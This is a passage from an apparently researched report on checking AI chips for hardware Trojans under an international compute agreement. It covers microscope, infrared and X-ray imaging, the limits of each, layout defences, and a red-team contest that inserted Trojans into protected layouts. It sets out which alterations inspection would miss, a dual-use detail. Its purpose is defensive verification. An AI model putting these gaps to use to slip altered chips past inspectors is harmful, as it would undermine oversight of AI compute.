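*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, March 2026) reanalysed the published images. Its software reduces each cell to a list of via positions. To model each cell type, it lines up 50 examples and keeps only the vias that appear in most of them, so a speck of dirt on one example doesn't distort the model. It then flags a cell if another type fits it clearly better than the type on its label. Noise tends to make a cell fit every type worse, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm than under the 2023 method, which flagged any cell that fitted its own label badly.

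The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the Blue Team had missed.

| Chip | Replaced cells found, 2023 | False positives, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False positives, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Dorschel and colleagues' figures show that false positives fell on only two of the four chips, although their text gives the number as three. On the 65 nm chip, the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. The older method compares whole pictures and is less affected by such flaws, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods.

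The analysis takes little computing power or labor. For the 28 nm chip, an ordinary laptop needed about 24 hours, most of it to locate the vias, and a person spent another two to four hours on manual review. However, the results of the 2023 experiment were already public, so this was not a blind test. Someone should repeat it on a chip whose changes the analysts don't know.

Dorschel and colleagues also found that some cells with different functions look alike in these images and that better imaging alone won't solve this. Designers can, however, leave such cells out of a chip's design.

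### Changes that the images don't show

Photographs from the back show the cells but not most of the wiring above them. If a foundry rerouted a wire without adding or replacing a cell, this inspection would miss it. To check the wiring, a laboratory would have to strip the chip one layer at a time and photograph each layer. An advanced AI chip has more than a dozen wiring layers, so this would take several times as much work, although the upper layers have thicker wires and can be photographed in less detail.

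Ordinary imaging can also miss dopant-level Trojans, though some special techniques make differences in doping visible under an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues expect that producing uniformly good images this way across a whole die would be expensive and difficult. Inspectors could reserve these techniques for a few small circuits, such as the licence checker and the random-number generator.

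The study also compared only standard cells. Memory blocks take up much of an AI chip's area, and inspectors would need a different method to compare those. Memory should be easier to check than ordinary logic because a memory block repeats the same small pattern thousands of times, so an irregularity would stand out.

### How long an AI chip would take

The Blue Team's microscope took 36 hours to photograph 0.96 square millimetres of a 28 nm chip, or about 37 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would take about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years of continuous work, to photograph an AI die of 800 square millimetres. The table extrapolates the study's figures to a small security component and a whole AI die, since no one seems to have published such an inspection of a complete AI chip. The last row uses the 370 chips that the sample claim would require if the test were perfect.

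| | Security component, 1 mm² | AI die, 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging one chip | 37 hours | 30,000 hours |
| False positives on one chip, 2023 method | about 370 | about 300,000 |
| Imaging 370 chips on one microscope | 1.6 years | about 1,260 years |

Two microscopes could photograph 370 small security components in under ten months, but photographing 370 AI dies in a year would take more than 1,200 microscopes. Inspectors would also have to check false positives. At a minute each, checking 300,000 on one die would take one person 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

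The rate is uncertain. The 65 nm chip took about 12 hours per square millimetre and the 40 nm chip about 50, so the time evidently depends on the microscope's settings as well as transistor size. At those rates, an AI die would take between 10,000 and 40,000 hours.

AI chips also have much smaller cells. A logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, while one on the H100's process is roughly a quarter of that. To see the same detail, inspectors would need pixels a quarter as wide, which means 16 times as many pixels. If each pixel took as long to image as before, one die would take 480,000 hours, or 55 years.

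Faster microscopes could greatly reduce the imaging time. The German company Zeiss sells electron microscopes that scan with up to 91 beams at once. If every beam worked as fast as the Bochum microscope, one of these could photograph an 800-square-millimetre die in about two weeks at the 28 nm level of detail, or about seven months with the smaller pixels. These are best-case figures, since nobody appears to have published a Trojan inspection of an AI chip using such a machine.

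Inspectors would not save time by photographing only a random tenth of each die. If an alteration is confined to one spot and they don't know where it is, they would be a tenth as likely to see it on each altered chip, so they would have to sample about ten times as many chips for the same detection probability. The microscopes would photograph the same total area, and the inspectors would destroy 3,700 chips instead of 370.

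Inspectors can save time by concentrating on the circuits that can reach the licence counter. The design review should already have traced these, and inspectors could photograph all of them on every sampled chip. They would still need to examine some whole dies, because a foundry could add a new connection from a part of the chip that the reviewers had considered harmless. To look for a change that is in every chip, inspectors could divide the work of imaging one die among several laboratories, with each imaging a different area on a different chip.

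### Infrared light

Other kinds of imaging could avoid destroying the chip, but each gives up something important.

| Method | Smallest detail | Speed in published work | Condition of the chip afterwards | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, from the back | Vias within single cells at 28 nm | 0.96 mm² in 36 hours | Destroyed | Specialist laboratory |
| Infrared | About 1 micrometre | Seconds per mm² | Unharmed | Modified digital camera |
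| X-ray ptychography | 4 nanometres at best | A cube 20 micrometres wide in under 3 hours, in a separate experiment | Intact, with possible radiation damage | Building-sized X-ray source |
| Tabletop X-ray microscope | 160 nanometres | 0.0001 mm² in 20 days | Thinned and coated with platinum | Ordinary laboratory room |

Infrared inspection works because silicon is transparent to light with a wavelength above about 1,000 nanometres. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, removed the infrared filter from ordinary digital cameras and shone infrared lamps at the backs of chips. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest metal layer and returns to the camera. This works even after the chip is attached to a circuit board.

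The wavelength of the light limits the detail. Huang's sharpest picture has pixels 1.13 micrometres wide, larger than a logic gate made in a 28 nm process. It shows memory blocks, input and output circuits, and areas of logic, but no individual gates.

Huang later built a machine that automatically photographs whole chips in minutes. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, on Huang's blog bunnie studios, gives its speed as seconds per square millimetre. At five seconds per square millimetre, imaging an 800-square-millimetre die would take a little over an hour. A factory could realistically do this for every guarantee processor and for a large sample of AI chips.

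Infrared imaging would be most useful against die substitution. A different die would usually have its memory and logic in different places, and an infrared image would show this at once. Small additions are harder to see. Huang estimates that on a 22 nm chip, infrared can limit hidden logic to a couple of dozen extra flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). On the most advanced chips, infrared could reliably reveal a Trojan only if the tests forced it to use hundreds of gates, so a 100-gate trigger could escape detection.

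As with power recordings, inspectors could take an infrared picture of each sampled chip before dismantling it, then use the picture as a reference if the chip matched its layout.

The packaging and the silicon can prevent this. According to slides from a talk at 38C3, a hacker congress in Germany, the method needs bare silicon with no film or paint and does not work on chips in plastic packages. The silicon must also be lightly doped, as it is at "TSMC-like" foundries, because heavily doped silicon scatters too much light. The slides suggest, with a question mark, that Intel and China's SMIC use heavily doped silicon. An agreement between the United States and China would need to settle that question early, since a method that worked on chips from Taiwan but not on those from China's leading foundry would favour one side.

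Infrared inspection also conflicts with tamper protection. Flashbots notes that the back of the chip must be exposed, which rules out common defences such as a protective mesh or an epoxy coating. Inspectors would have to photograph a guarantee processor before it went into its enclosure, then watch it until someone sealed it inside.

At least one chip, Huang's Baochip-1x, was designed with this kind of inspection in mind. Open Source For You's *Verifiable Silicon Debuts at Scale* reports that it would debut in the electronic badges for the DEF CON 34 security conference, and that users can verify that the silicon "matches its published design". That claim is too strong if infrared imaging is the only check, because infrared imaging can confirm the main blocks but can't resolve every gate and wire.

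### X-rays

X-rays pass through a whole chip, including its wiring, so they could reveal rerouted connections that photographs taken from the back don't show. But no X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show modern transistors.

Ptychography gets around this by computing the image. The instrument moves the chip in tiny steps through an X-ray beam and records how the chip scatters the beam at each step. The areas illuminated at neighbouring steps overlap, which gives a computer enough information to work out the chip's structure. The researchers then rotate the chip and repeat the process to build a three-dimensional image, as in a hospital CT scan.

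A team at the Paul Scherrer Institute reached a resolution of 15 nanometres in 2017 and 4 nanometres in 2024. A slight wobble in the X-ray beam had limited the resolution by blurring long exposures. The team took many short exposures instead, used them to track the wobble, and combined those in which the beam was in the same position.

The 4-nanometre image needed 40 hours of data from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron the size of a large building. An upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory cut this to one hour, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

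The volumes scanned are still tiny. In *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022) scanned a cube 20 micrometres wide in less than three hours at a British synchrotron. Covering one square millimetre would take 2,500 such scans, or about ten months at three hours each. An 800-square-millimetre AI die would take nearly 700 years, or about 17 years on a machine 40 times faster.

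The Swiss team of Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues acknowledges in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods "lack the necessary throughput for large-scale microchip inspection". The team proposes using the regular, layered structure of chips to speed up imaging, which would also reduce the X-ray dose and the damage it causes. Inspectors would need to show that a chip still works reliably after imaging before returning it to its owner, even though the method is usually called non-destructive.

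Only a few synchrotrons can do this work, and Huang points out that someone could tamper with a chip on the way there or back. Smaller instruments would let each party inspect chips in its own secure laboratory. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Levine, Alpert and colleagues, 2023) describes one that the US standards institute NIST and Sandia National Laboratories built for this purpose. It fires electrons at a thin layer of platinum on the chip, producing X-rays from a spot about 100 nanometres wide.

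Levine and colleagues imaged 100 square micrometres of an older 130 nm chip, with wires as narrow as 160 nanometres, and compared the image with the design file feature by feature. The wiring matched, but the image also contained the foundry's filler shapes, which were not in the file. Treaty inspectors would need the foundry to supply its record of the filler so that nobody could hide a change among those shapes.

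The data for *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits Using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2024) took 20 days to collect. At that rate, imaging one square millimetre would take nearly 550 years. The paper estimates that a larger version of the detector would be 14 times faster. A commercial X-ray camera might be about 850 times faster, reducing the time to about eight months, but it couldn't distinguish different metals.

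Imaging finer detail would take even longer. Levine and colleagues explain that, for a given volume of a thin sample, the number of X-rays needed rises with the fourth power of the resolution. Seeing features half as wide would therefore take 16 times as many X-rays, and going from 160 nanometres to 16 would take 10,000 times as many.

Through its RAVEN programme (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics), the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, sought a tool that could image every layer of a 10 nm chip, over an area of one square centimetre, in less than 25 days. No public result appears to show that anyone achieved this. The British synchrotron scan would have to be more than 1,000 times faster to cover that area in 25 days. Even a tool that met the target would need about seven months to image one H100 die.

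For now, X-rays are useful for examining a small area closely. If the electron microscope shows an odd cell on one chip, inspectors could X-ray the wiring around the same position on another chip from the same wafer, without stripping that chip layer by layer.

### Keeping the images confidential

A sharp image of a chip reveals many of the same secrets as its layout. A foundry that keeps layout files confidential probably won't want such images to become public, as Flashbots notes. A design house that released them might even lose access to the foundry's best processes.

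Flashbots suggests giving the layout to a few verifiers whom the foundry trusts. They would compare it with the images and publish only the verdict. For a treaty, each side would need at least one verifier of its own in the group.

The comparison needs only part of the layout. The Bochum software uses the position and type of each cell, and the 2026 method compares only via patterns. A foundry could therefore give inspectors a reduced file with this information and leave out the upper wiring. The inspectors would have to confirm that the reduced file came from the approved layout. For example, both sides could run the same extraction program on the layout file whose hash they signed.

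The Bochum data set shows that some chip images and layouts can be published. It pairs real images with anonymised layouts and doesn't reveal whose cell libraries the chips use. But those chips were research designs on older processes, and an expert might recognise a leading foundry's cells even without a label.

It would be practical to keep the full images in an isolated room like the one for design reviews and release only small crops of flagged cells, each with its position and a picture of a sound cell of the same type. A crop a few micrometres wide reveals little about the rest of the chip. The laboratory should keep the full images under both sides' seals, because later reviewers may need them to confirm a finding and the original chip no longer exists.

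## Designing chips and factories so that inspection is easier

At the speed Puschner and colleagues reached on their 28 nm chip, one electron microscope would need about 37 hours to photograph a one-square-millimetre security chip and more than three years to photograph an AI die. Better microscopes would help, but the parties can save even more work by agreeing on designs that leave inspectors less to check.

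### A small processor on an older process

A guarantee processor doesn't have to be fast, so the parties could choose an older manufacturing process for it. The processor would have the same number of gates, but they would be larger and easier to see. In 2020 Google and the American foundry SkyWater published a cell library for a 130 nm process. With a library like that, the parties could publish the entire layout and the microscope images without exposing a foundry's secrets.

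Gates in that library are nearly three micrometres tall. An infrared camera with pixels about one micrometre wide might show where each gate is, though probably not what type it is. Inspectors could photograph every processor this way without destroying any. Older processes also give each side more choice of a factory it is willing to rely on, because many foundries, including several in China, can run them.

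Larger features are also easier to tamper with. Engineers use focused ion beams to cut and rejoin wires on finished chips. Petrie (2025) notes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that the most common focused ion beam tools can't resolve the features on leading AI chips. The same tools could edit a 130 nm processor, so it would depend heavily on its tamper-proof enclosure.

Open components would save some design work. OpenTitan can serve as a separate chip, but Caliptra would need more adapting because its designers meant it to go inside a larger one. Aarne and Petrie also mention seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved mathematically that its code follows its specification. seL4 would help with the processor's firmware, although the proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

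A guarantee processor can act only on the signals it receives. If it measures usage with a counter on the AI chip, inspectors also have to examine that counter and everything that can change it. A better design would have the processor control something the operator needs, such as the AI chip's links to other chips. Inspectors could then concentrate on whether the AI chip has any other way to communicate.

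### Thousands of security blocks on the AI chip

Someone who defeats a single guarantee processor gains control of the whole device. Petrie's alternative is to spread thousands of small, independent "security blocks" across the AI chip. Each block works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends this number to the licence issuer, which signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
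3. The block checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing a small job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data.

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 per cent of the transistors on an H100.

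In this design, the key used to check licences is public and wired into the circuit, so inspectors can read it from the layout and check it on a sampled chip. The factory also doesn't have to load a secret that someone could copy.

The large number of blocks also makes some kinds of tampering easier to find. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks to run the chip without a licence. If a foundry altered half of 10,000 blocks, inspectors who photographed ten at random would have a 99.9 per cent chance of including an altered one. They could therefore photograph small patches of the die instead of all of it.

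This calculation no longer works if the blocks share a weak point. For instance, a factory test signal might reach every block and reset all the allowances at once. A flaw in the common source design would also affect them all. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block, some with different cryptography and some with none, but reviewers would then have more designs to check.

An operator might also find a way to compute using only parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for computing and moving data. That audit covers the whole AI chip, including the parts its maker most wants to keep secret, whereas a guarantee processor is meant to avoid much of this auditing.

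Having thousands of blocks also does not protect against a hidden shutdown. The chip needs every block to do its job, so a saboteur might disable it by altering only one. The random numbers are also a concern, because nobody can tell them from encrypted data by looking at them. Petrie estimates that the chip sends out around 10 kilobytes of data and acknowledges that this may worry the owners of isolated data centres. Ten kilobytes is far too little to carry a large AI model but more than enough for a secret key.

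Petrie also warns that the blocks could complicate the chip's physical design and that a faulty block could stop legitimate work. A guarantee processor seems the better choice for a first agreement, because the parties could review and image it much sooner. Security blocks would make more sense later, if the main worry became buyers skilled enough to break into enclosures.

### Leaving no room for additions

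Another approach is to make the layout harder to alter. Standard cells sit in rows divided into small slots called placement sites. Designers typically fill only 60 to 70 per cent of the sites, to leave room for wiring, and a foundry could use the rest for a hidden circuit. Putting filler cells in the empty sites doesn't prevent this, because the foundry can remove them without affecting how the chip works.

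*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes ICAS, a tool that measures how vulnerable a chip layout is to Trojan insertion. ICAS finds gaps large enough for a given Trojan, places where the Trojan could connect to important wires, and the distances between those gaps and places. The researchers applied it to more than 60 layouts of a processor, an encryption circuit and a signal-processing circuit.

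Packing the processor more tightly, up to 90 per cent full, removed many of the large gaps but not all. A second defence, filling the sites nearest to important circuits with working logic, also left openings. Across the protected layouts, ICAS still found between tens and thousands of ways to add a Trojan. The Trojans needed between 20 and 2,553 placement sites. ICAS took between 38 seconds and 18 minutes per processor layout, so treaty reviewers could run a similar check before approving a design. However, a tighter layout may not leave engineers enough room to route the wires or make the chip run at its intended speed.

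These measurements were based on the assumption that an attacker would use existing gaps. Trippel and colleagues thought that moving cells to make new gaps would be extremely difficult, especially within the usual three months of production. A later competition tested that assumption.

### The red-versus-blue competition

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, published by Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues in December 2024, describes a contest between defenders and attackers of chip layouts. Four blue teams, with 23 designers in total, spent an estimated 3,240 hours protecting six encryption circuits. A red team of three experts spent about 1,080 hours preparing 36 Trojans and the tools to insert them. The layouts used an academic design kit for a 7 nm process. Neither side could use filler cells, and the protected circuits still had to meet manufacturing and timing rules.

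The blue teams made the red team's work harder, but none kept out every Trojan. When its tools could rearrange existing cells, the red team fitted every Trojan into every layout. But most of these altered layouts broke manufacturing or timing rules, and an attacker would have to fix at least the manufacturing violations before production.

After the contest, the red team improved its tools and tried again on the layouts from the top three teams. In the table, "clean" means that an insertion broke none of the rules.

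| Layouts protected by | Clean insertions, contest tools | Clean insertions, improved tools | Average manufacturing violations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team B (first place) | 0 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 21, then 8 |
| Team C (second place) | 1 of 36 | 5 of 36 | 10, then 7 |
| Team A (third place) | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 52, then 35 |

Knechtel and colleagues report that the number of attempts with violations fell by 44 per cent, but they count an attempt more than once if it broke several kinds of rule. If each attempt is counted once, the number with violations fell by 16 per cent, from 107 to 90 out of 108. Clean insertions still rose from 1 to 18, and each attempt took only tens of minutes.

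The winning team's layouts were the easiest to attack with the improved tools. Removing large gaps from a layout does not always prevent an attacker from adding a Trojan. For one circuit, Team B had removed every gap of 20 or more adjacent sites, but the red team still inserted a Trojan with its contest tools without breaking any manufacturing rules.

This matters for newer defences that use the same measure. *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (Eslami, Johara and colleagues, July 2025) describes software that closes gaps by moving nearby cells slightly. It removed every gap of 20 or more sites from 12 test circuits, moving no more than 58 cells in any of them. A combined score for power, speed, area and routing worsened by only 0.13 per cent on average. With so small a penalty, a designer has little reason not to use it, but the competition shows that inspectors would still need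 imaging afterwards.

*TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate defence that combines tight packing with logic locking, in which a circuit works correctly only after someone loads a secret key. The protected layouts filled 93.6 to 99 per cent of the available sites but used about 18 per cent more power. Seven or eight of nine Trojans became harder to insert, depending on the version, but the defence did not make insertion impossible. Locking also assumes that the foundry doesn't know the key, which may be false if one government controls both the foundry and the design house.

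The competition measured whether the red team could add Trojans, not whether it could hide them from inspectors. In a loosely packed layout, a foundry might add a hundred gates without touching anything else. In a tightly packed one, it may also have to move or replace many legitimate cells, and inspectors could find each change by comparing images of the chip with the approved layout. But a foundry with few gaps to fill might replace cells instead of adding them, and the Bochum software missed some replaced cells but no added ones. Tight packing is still worthwhile if it costs little, mainly because it could leave inspectors more evidence.

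### Look-alike cells and guard wires

Designers who leave out cells that look alike in microscope images would have to exclude both cells in each pair, because a foundry could still replace one with the other if the approved design used only one. With fewer cells to choose from, the design software might produce a larger or slower circuit. That would matter little for a licence checker, but it might be unacceptable for an AI chip's arithmetic units.

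Guard wires protect the connections between cells. A Trojan usually needs to connect to a wire that carries something important, such as a key. In *T-TER*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) surround these wires with guard wires, whose only function is to block access. A foundry would have to remove or reroute a guard wire to reach a protected one. Testers can detect a missing guard wire by checking for a continuous electrical connection, and a rerouted one by sending a pulse along it and timing the reflection, which shows its length.

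In layouts for a 45 nm process, guard wires covered every exposed surface of the wires chosen for protection, including more than 1,000 in an encryption circuit. Power use and speed changed by less than 1 per cent. Testers would compare each guard wire's measured length with its calculated length, so they wouldn't need a trusted reference chip. The test doesn't damage the chip, so a factory could check every unit.

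Trippel and colleagues only simulated the length measurements. The smallest detour would add 0.28 micrometres to a guard wire, which delays the pulse by about 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond). The best published instruments have an error of about 2.6 femtoseconds, so testers would need to average up to 14 measurements to be 95 per cent confident of detecting the detour. The finest wires on a leading AI chip are about five times closer together. If the smallest detour shrank in proportion and the instruments did not improve, testers would need about 25 times as many measurements, or up to about 350.

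Guard wires work best when only a small part of the chip needs protection, because there would be no room to guard nearly every wire. They would suit the wires that carry licence approvals or change the counter, if the design review had already identified those wires. They would not expose a change inside a cell.

### Two processors that must agree

Instead of making tampering easier to see, the parties can make it less useful. Aarne and Petrie suggest pairing guarantee processors from rival blocs for this purpose but leave the technical details for later work. In practice, different tasks would need different kinds of agreement:

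- **Licences.** Each processor checks the licence separately. A small circuit lets the AI chip run only if both approve.
- **Usage reports.** Each processor signs the same record with its own key. Inspectors accept the report only if the records match and both signatures are valid.
- **Random numbers.** Two honest processors should produce different numbers. The device combines them bit by bit, after both processors have committed to their choices, so neither bloc can control the result.

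Each bloc could concentrate on checking its own processor. The two blocs would still have to jointly inspect the comparison circuit, its connections to the AI chip, and the enclosure, but the comparison circuit could be very small.

A stray particle can flip a bit in a healthy processor, which would make the outputs disagree and lock the device. If this happened to one device in a thousand each year, a fleet of a million would have 1,000 false lock-ups a year, and each would look like possible sabotage. The device could repeat the calculation before locking and record every mismatch. The blocs would also have to install firmware updates at the same time, so either bloc could delay an urgent repair by refusing to approve it.

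Pairing is affordable because guarantee processors are small. Pairing AI chips would mean buying at least two chips to get the useful work of one. Chips from different designers also often round their results differently.

### Circuits that prove their results

The parties could also leave the AI chip untrusted and have a simpler chip from a trusted factory check its results. Engineers call this a verifiable ASIC. This works because checking an answer can take much less work than producing it.

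AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a chip multiplies matrices A and B and reports the answer as C. The checker chooses a random list of zeros and ones, called r. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C multiplied by r:

> A × (B × r) = C × r

The two sides always match if C is correct and match at most half the time if it is wrong, so ten checks with fresh random lists reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a thousand. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 550 billion multiplications, while one check takes about 200 million.

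Even so, checking a whole AI chip this way would be difficult. An H100 working at the training speed assumed earlier would finish one of these multiplications in less than three milliseconds, so the second chip would have to take in about 150 gigabytes of data a second to check them all. That is far too much for a small processor made on an older process. AI chips also round their results, so the two sides of the equation would not match exactly even on a chip that was working as designed.

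Some steps in an AI model have no shortcut this simple. General proof systems can cover them, but producing a proof has typically taken thousands of times as much computing as the original task. Even a tenfold increase would raise the number of chips needed for a training run from 2,900 to 29,000.

Correct answers are also not the main thing an AI agreement needs, since an unlicensed training run can produce them, and so can a chip that secretly leaks its key. Verifiable circuits are better suited to detecting sabotage of important calculations, perhaps by checking a random selection of them. They could also help confirm that a reported calculation produced the reported result, but not that the operator reported every calculation.

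### Overseeing production

Inspectors would need fewer tests on finished chips if they could watch the factory make them. Aarne and Petrie propose a set of measures aimed mainly at the guarantee processor:

| Measure | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Locked equipment | Machines make only the approved design unless a representative of the international body authorises a change | Someone has to verify the lock and the masks |
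| Resident observers | Cameras run continuously, and each major bloc keeps someone on site | Observers may see only what the factory's records show |
| Staff controls | The factory restricts access and checks employees for links to intelligence agencies | A government can recruit someone after the check |
| Independent testing | Random assignment sends chips from each production line to different test sites | The sites may all use tests with the same blind spot |
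| Authorised attacks | Teams, including intelligence agencies, earn rewards for compromising the process | A successful team may keep its best method secret |

A lithography machine prints the pattern on whatever mask is loaded, so a lock that checked only the name of the production job would not stop someone from using an altered mask. The observers should keep the masks under both sides' seals and record each use. If this ruled out a second mask set, all the chips would come from the same masks, and inspectors could check for a mask change by imaging a few chips. They might need to image hundreds if only some chips were altered. They would still need a larger random sample to look for dies that someone swapped during packaging.

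Staffing would be manageable. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so two blocs that each kept one observer on duty would need ten people per factory, or about 200 across all of the nearly 20 facilities that make leading AI chips. But one observer can't follow hundreds of machines and thousands of wafers, so most observers would spend their time checking camera footage and production records.

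The foundry might also object because the observers could learn about its process or its other customers. A separate production line for guarantee processors would reduce this problem and would be much cheaper to set up on an older process than on the one used for AI chips.

### Would production still be the weakest link?

Aarne and Petrie argue that these measures create "several, largely independent layers of detection". An attacker would have to compromise several machines without the observers noticing, alter particular batches and rig the random assignment to send them to a corrupt test site. Even then, the attack would succeed only if the final sample or the imaging missed the altered batches. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even imperfect oversight would probably make production harder to attack than some other part of the system.

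The argument depends on the layers being independent. Suppose a foundry alters 1,000 devices and, for illustration, the observers have a 50 per cent chance of noticing and the test sites a 20 per cent chance. If inspectors sample one device in a thousand and image them all with a perfect test, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching the batch. The foundry's chance of escaping all three layers is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.37, or about 15 per cent. If inspectors image only a tenth of the sample, the foundry's chance of escaping rises to 36 per cent.

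A government that controlled the factory could have a higher chance of escaping detection than either figure. It could prepare false records for the observers and choose an alteration that it knew the test sites and microscopes would miss. The same preparation would defeat several layers of inspection at once, so inspectors could no longer calculate the overall chance of escape by multiplying the chances for each layer.

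Whether production is the weakest link also depends on who is cheating. A buyer's state will hold the finished devices for years, and Aarne and Petrie concede that nobody could at first consider the enclosure perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access. Such a state may well find it easier to open devices after delivery than to corrupt a monitored factory, so the claim is plausible.

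This is less reassuring when the suspect is the chipmaker's own state. Even perfect production oversight would not catch a backdoor in the approved design. In that case, production might no longer be the weakest link, but only because the design review was weaker. If the parties reserved the strictest measures for guarantee processors, the factory making the AI chips might also remain vulnerable, because an altered AI chip could bypass a sound guarantee processor.

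No one appears to have tested the claim on a working production line. Aarne and Petrie would begin with a sample batch made under full oversight, then hold regular authorised attacks. These trials would be the best available evidence, but a few would prove little. If ten teams tried to get altered chips through and all failed, the true success rate for similar teams could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The trials would also be weak evidence of how well the line would resist a state that had spent years recruiting people inside the factory.

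## Judging the results and handling a suspected backdoor

At the end of an inspection, the parties have a design review, test results, images of a few chips, and the custody records that connect them. Each supports a different part of the claim, so the parties can't average them into a score. Strong evidence for one part, such as perfect images, doesn't make up for a gap in another, such as an unreviewed design or a broken seal on the samples.

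The parties also need a verdict between "sound" and "altered". If inspectors find a broken seal or a mismatch they can't explain, they should report that they couldn't verify the shipment. The IAEA already has this option. Baker explains that it can report a state when it can't verify compliance, even without proof that the state diverted nuclear material. In practice, the agency seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

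### What 100 images can show

Suppose a factory ships a million chips of one model. Inspectors draw 1,000 at random, test them while they run, and then image 100 of them. The running tests miss the alteration because nobody happens to send its trigger. Imaging has a 90 per cent chance of revealing the alteration in an affected chip, and its errors are independent from chip to chip. If f is the altered fraction of the shipment, the earlier sampling formula gives:

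> detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.9 × f)^100

| Altered chips in a million | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 60% |
| 1,000 | about 9% |
| 10 | about 0.1% |
| All of them, with a change that imaging can't see | 0% |

In the last row, all 100 images appear to match the layout, and a million images would too. This could happen in practice, because Dorschel and colleagues found look-alike cells in all four cell libraries they studied.

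If all 1,000 chips pass the running tests, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3,000 chips in the shipment would fail them. This helps rule out widespread faults such as an open test port.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes checking "a small number" of randomly selected chips. A sample of 100 would probably qualify, but to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered chip, inspectors would have to image about 330 chips if 10,000 were altered, 3,330 if 1,000 were, and 288,000 if 10 were. At the speed of the Bochum microscope, imaging 100 security chips of one square millimetre would take five months, and imaging 100 AI dies would take about 340 years.

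### Wording a clean result

If all 100 images match, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 33,000 chips carry a change that imaging can reveal. That is a weak limit, because about 2,900 altered H100s would be enough for the 100-day training run calculated earlier.

A clean result should also only slightly reduce a government's suspicion. Suppose the government thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the foundry had altered 10,000 chips. After 100 clean images, its estimate should fall to about 4 per cent. If it suspected 1,000 altered chips instead, its estimate should fall only to about 9 per cent. If it suspected a change that imaging can't detect, its estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

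Nuclear inspectors have had to word this kind of result before. In February 1999 the IAEA reported no indications that Iraq still had meaningful amounts of weapon-usable material. It added that it couldn't verify this with absolute certainty because such things can be hidden, according to the Arms Control Association. A similar statement about chips should include the numbers:

> We imaged 100 chips drawn at random from one million and found no unexplained difference from the approved layout. If 10,000 of the million had carried a change that our method recognises nine times in ten, we would have had about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one. Our method does not detect changes that leave a cell's visible pattern the same.

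Politicians will want to shorten this to "the chips passed". The agreement could require them to publish the full statement whenever they cite the result.

### From a flagged cell to a finding

Most flagged cells will be false alarms. At the rate that Puschner and colleagues had on their 28 nm chip, the software would flag about 37,000 cells on 100 small security chips. Inspectors need a fixed procedure for the few that they can't quickly dismiss:

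1. The laboratory stops work on the die, cleans the spot and photographs it again at higher magnification.
2. It photographs the same spot on another chip from the same lot, and preferably from the same wafer. A die as large as the H100's takes up nearly a whole mask, so a change to the mask should appear on every die on the wafer. If the second chip is sound, that doesn't clear the first, because a packager may have swapped in a single altered die.
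3. Inspectors seal the remaining stock, so that nobody can remove evidence, and then ask the maker to explain. The maker has to answer by a deadline and supply dated records.
4. A second laboratory examines the same die. It receives a list of several spots, most of them sound, without learning which one raised the alarm.
5. If the mismatch remains, inspectors widen the sample to other chips from the same wafer, lot, mask set and packaging plant.

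Even a dishonest explanation can be useful, because inspectors can check it. Baker describes how Syria told the IAEA it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents indicated that the barite was meant for acid filtration. A chipmaker who claims that an odd circuit is a routine repair should likewise have records of the repair from before the inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an industry interviewee who said that a mask change normally requires several layers of sign-off and leaves a paper trail.

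The results of these steps help inspectors distinguish the likely causes:

| Cause | Photographing it again | Other chips | Records and function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust or a flawed image | Usually disappears | Absent | None |
| Manufacturing defect | Remains, often as a broken or misshapen feature | Usually absent, but repeats if the mask is damaged | Often causes a fault that factory tests recorded |
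| Undocumented revision | Remains, as properly formed cells | Present in every chip made after a certain date | The maker has earlier records, and the change does what they describe |
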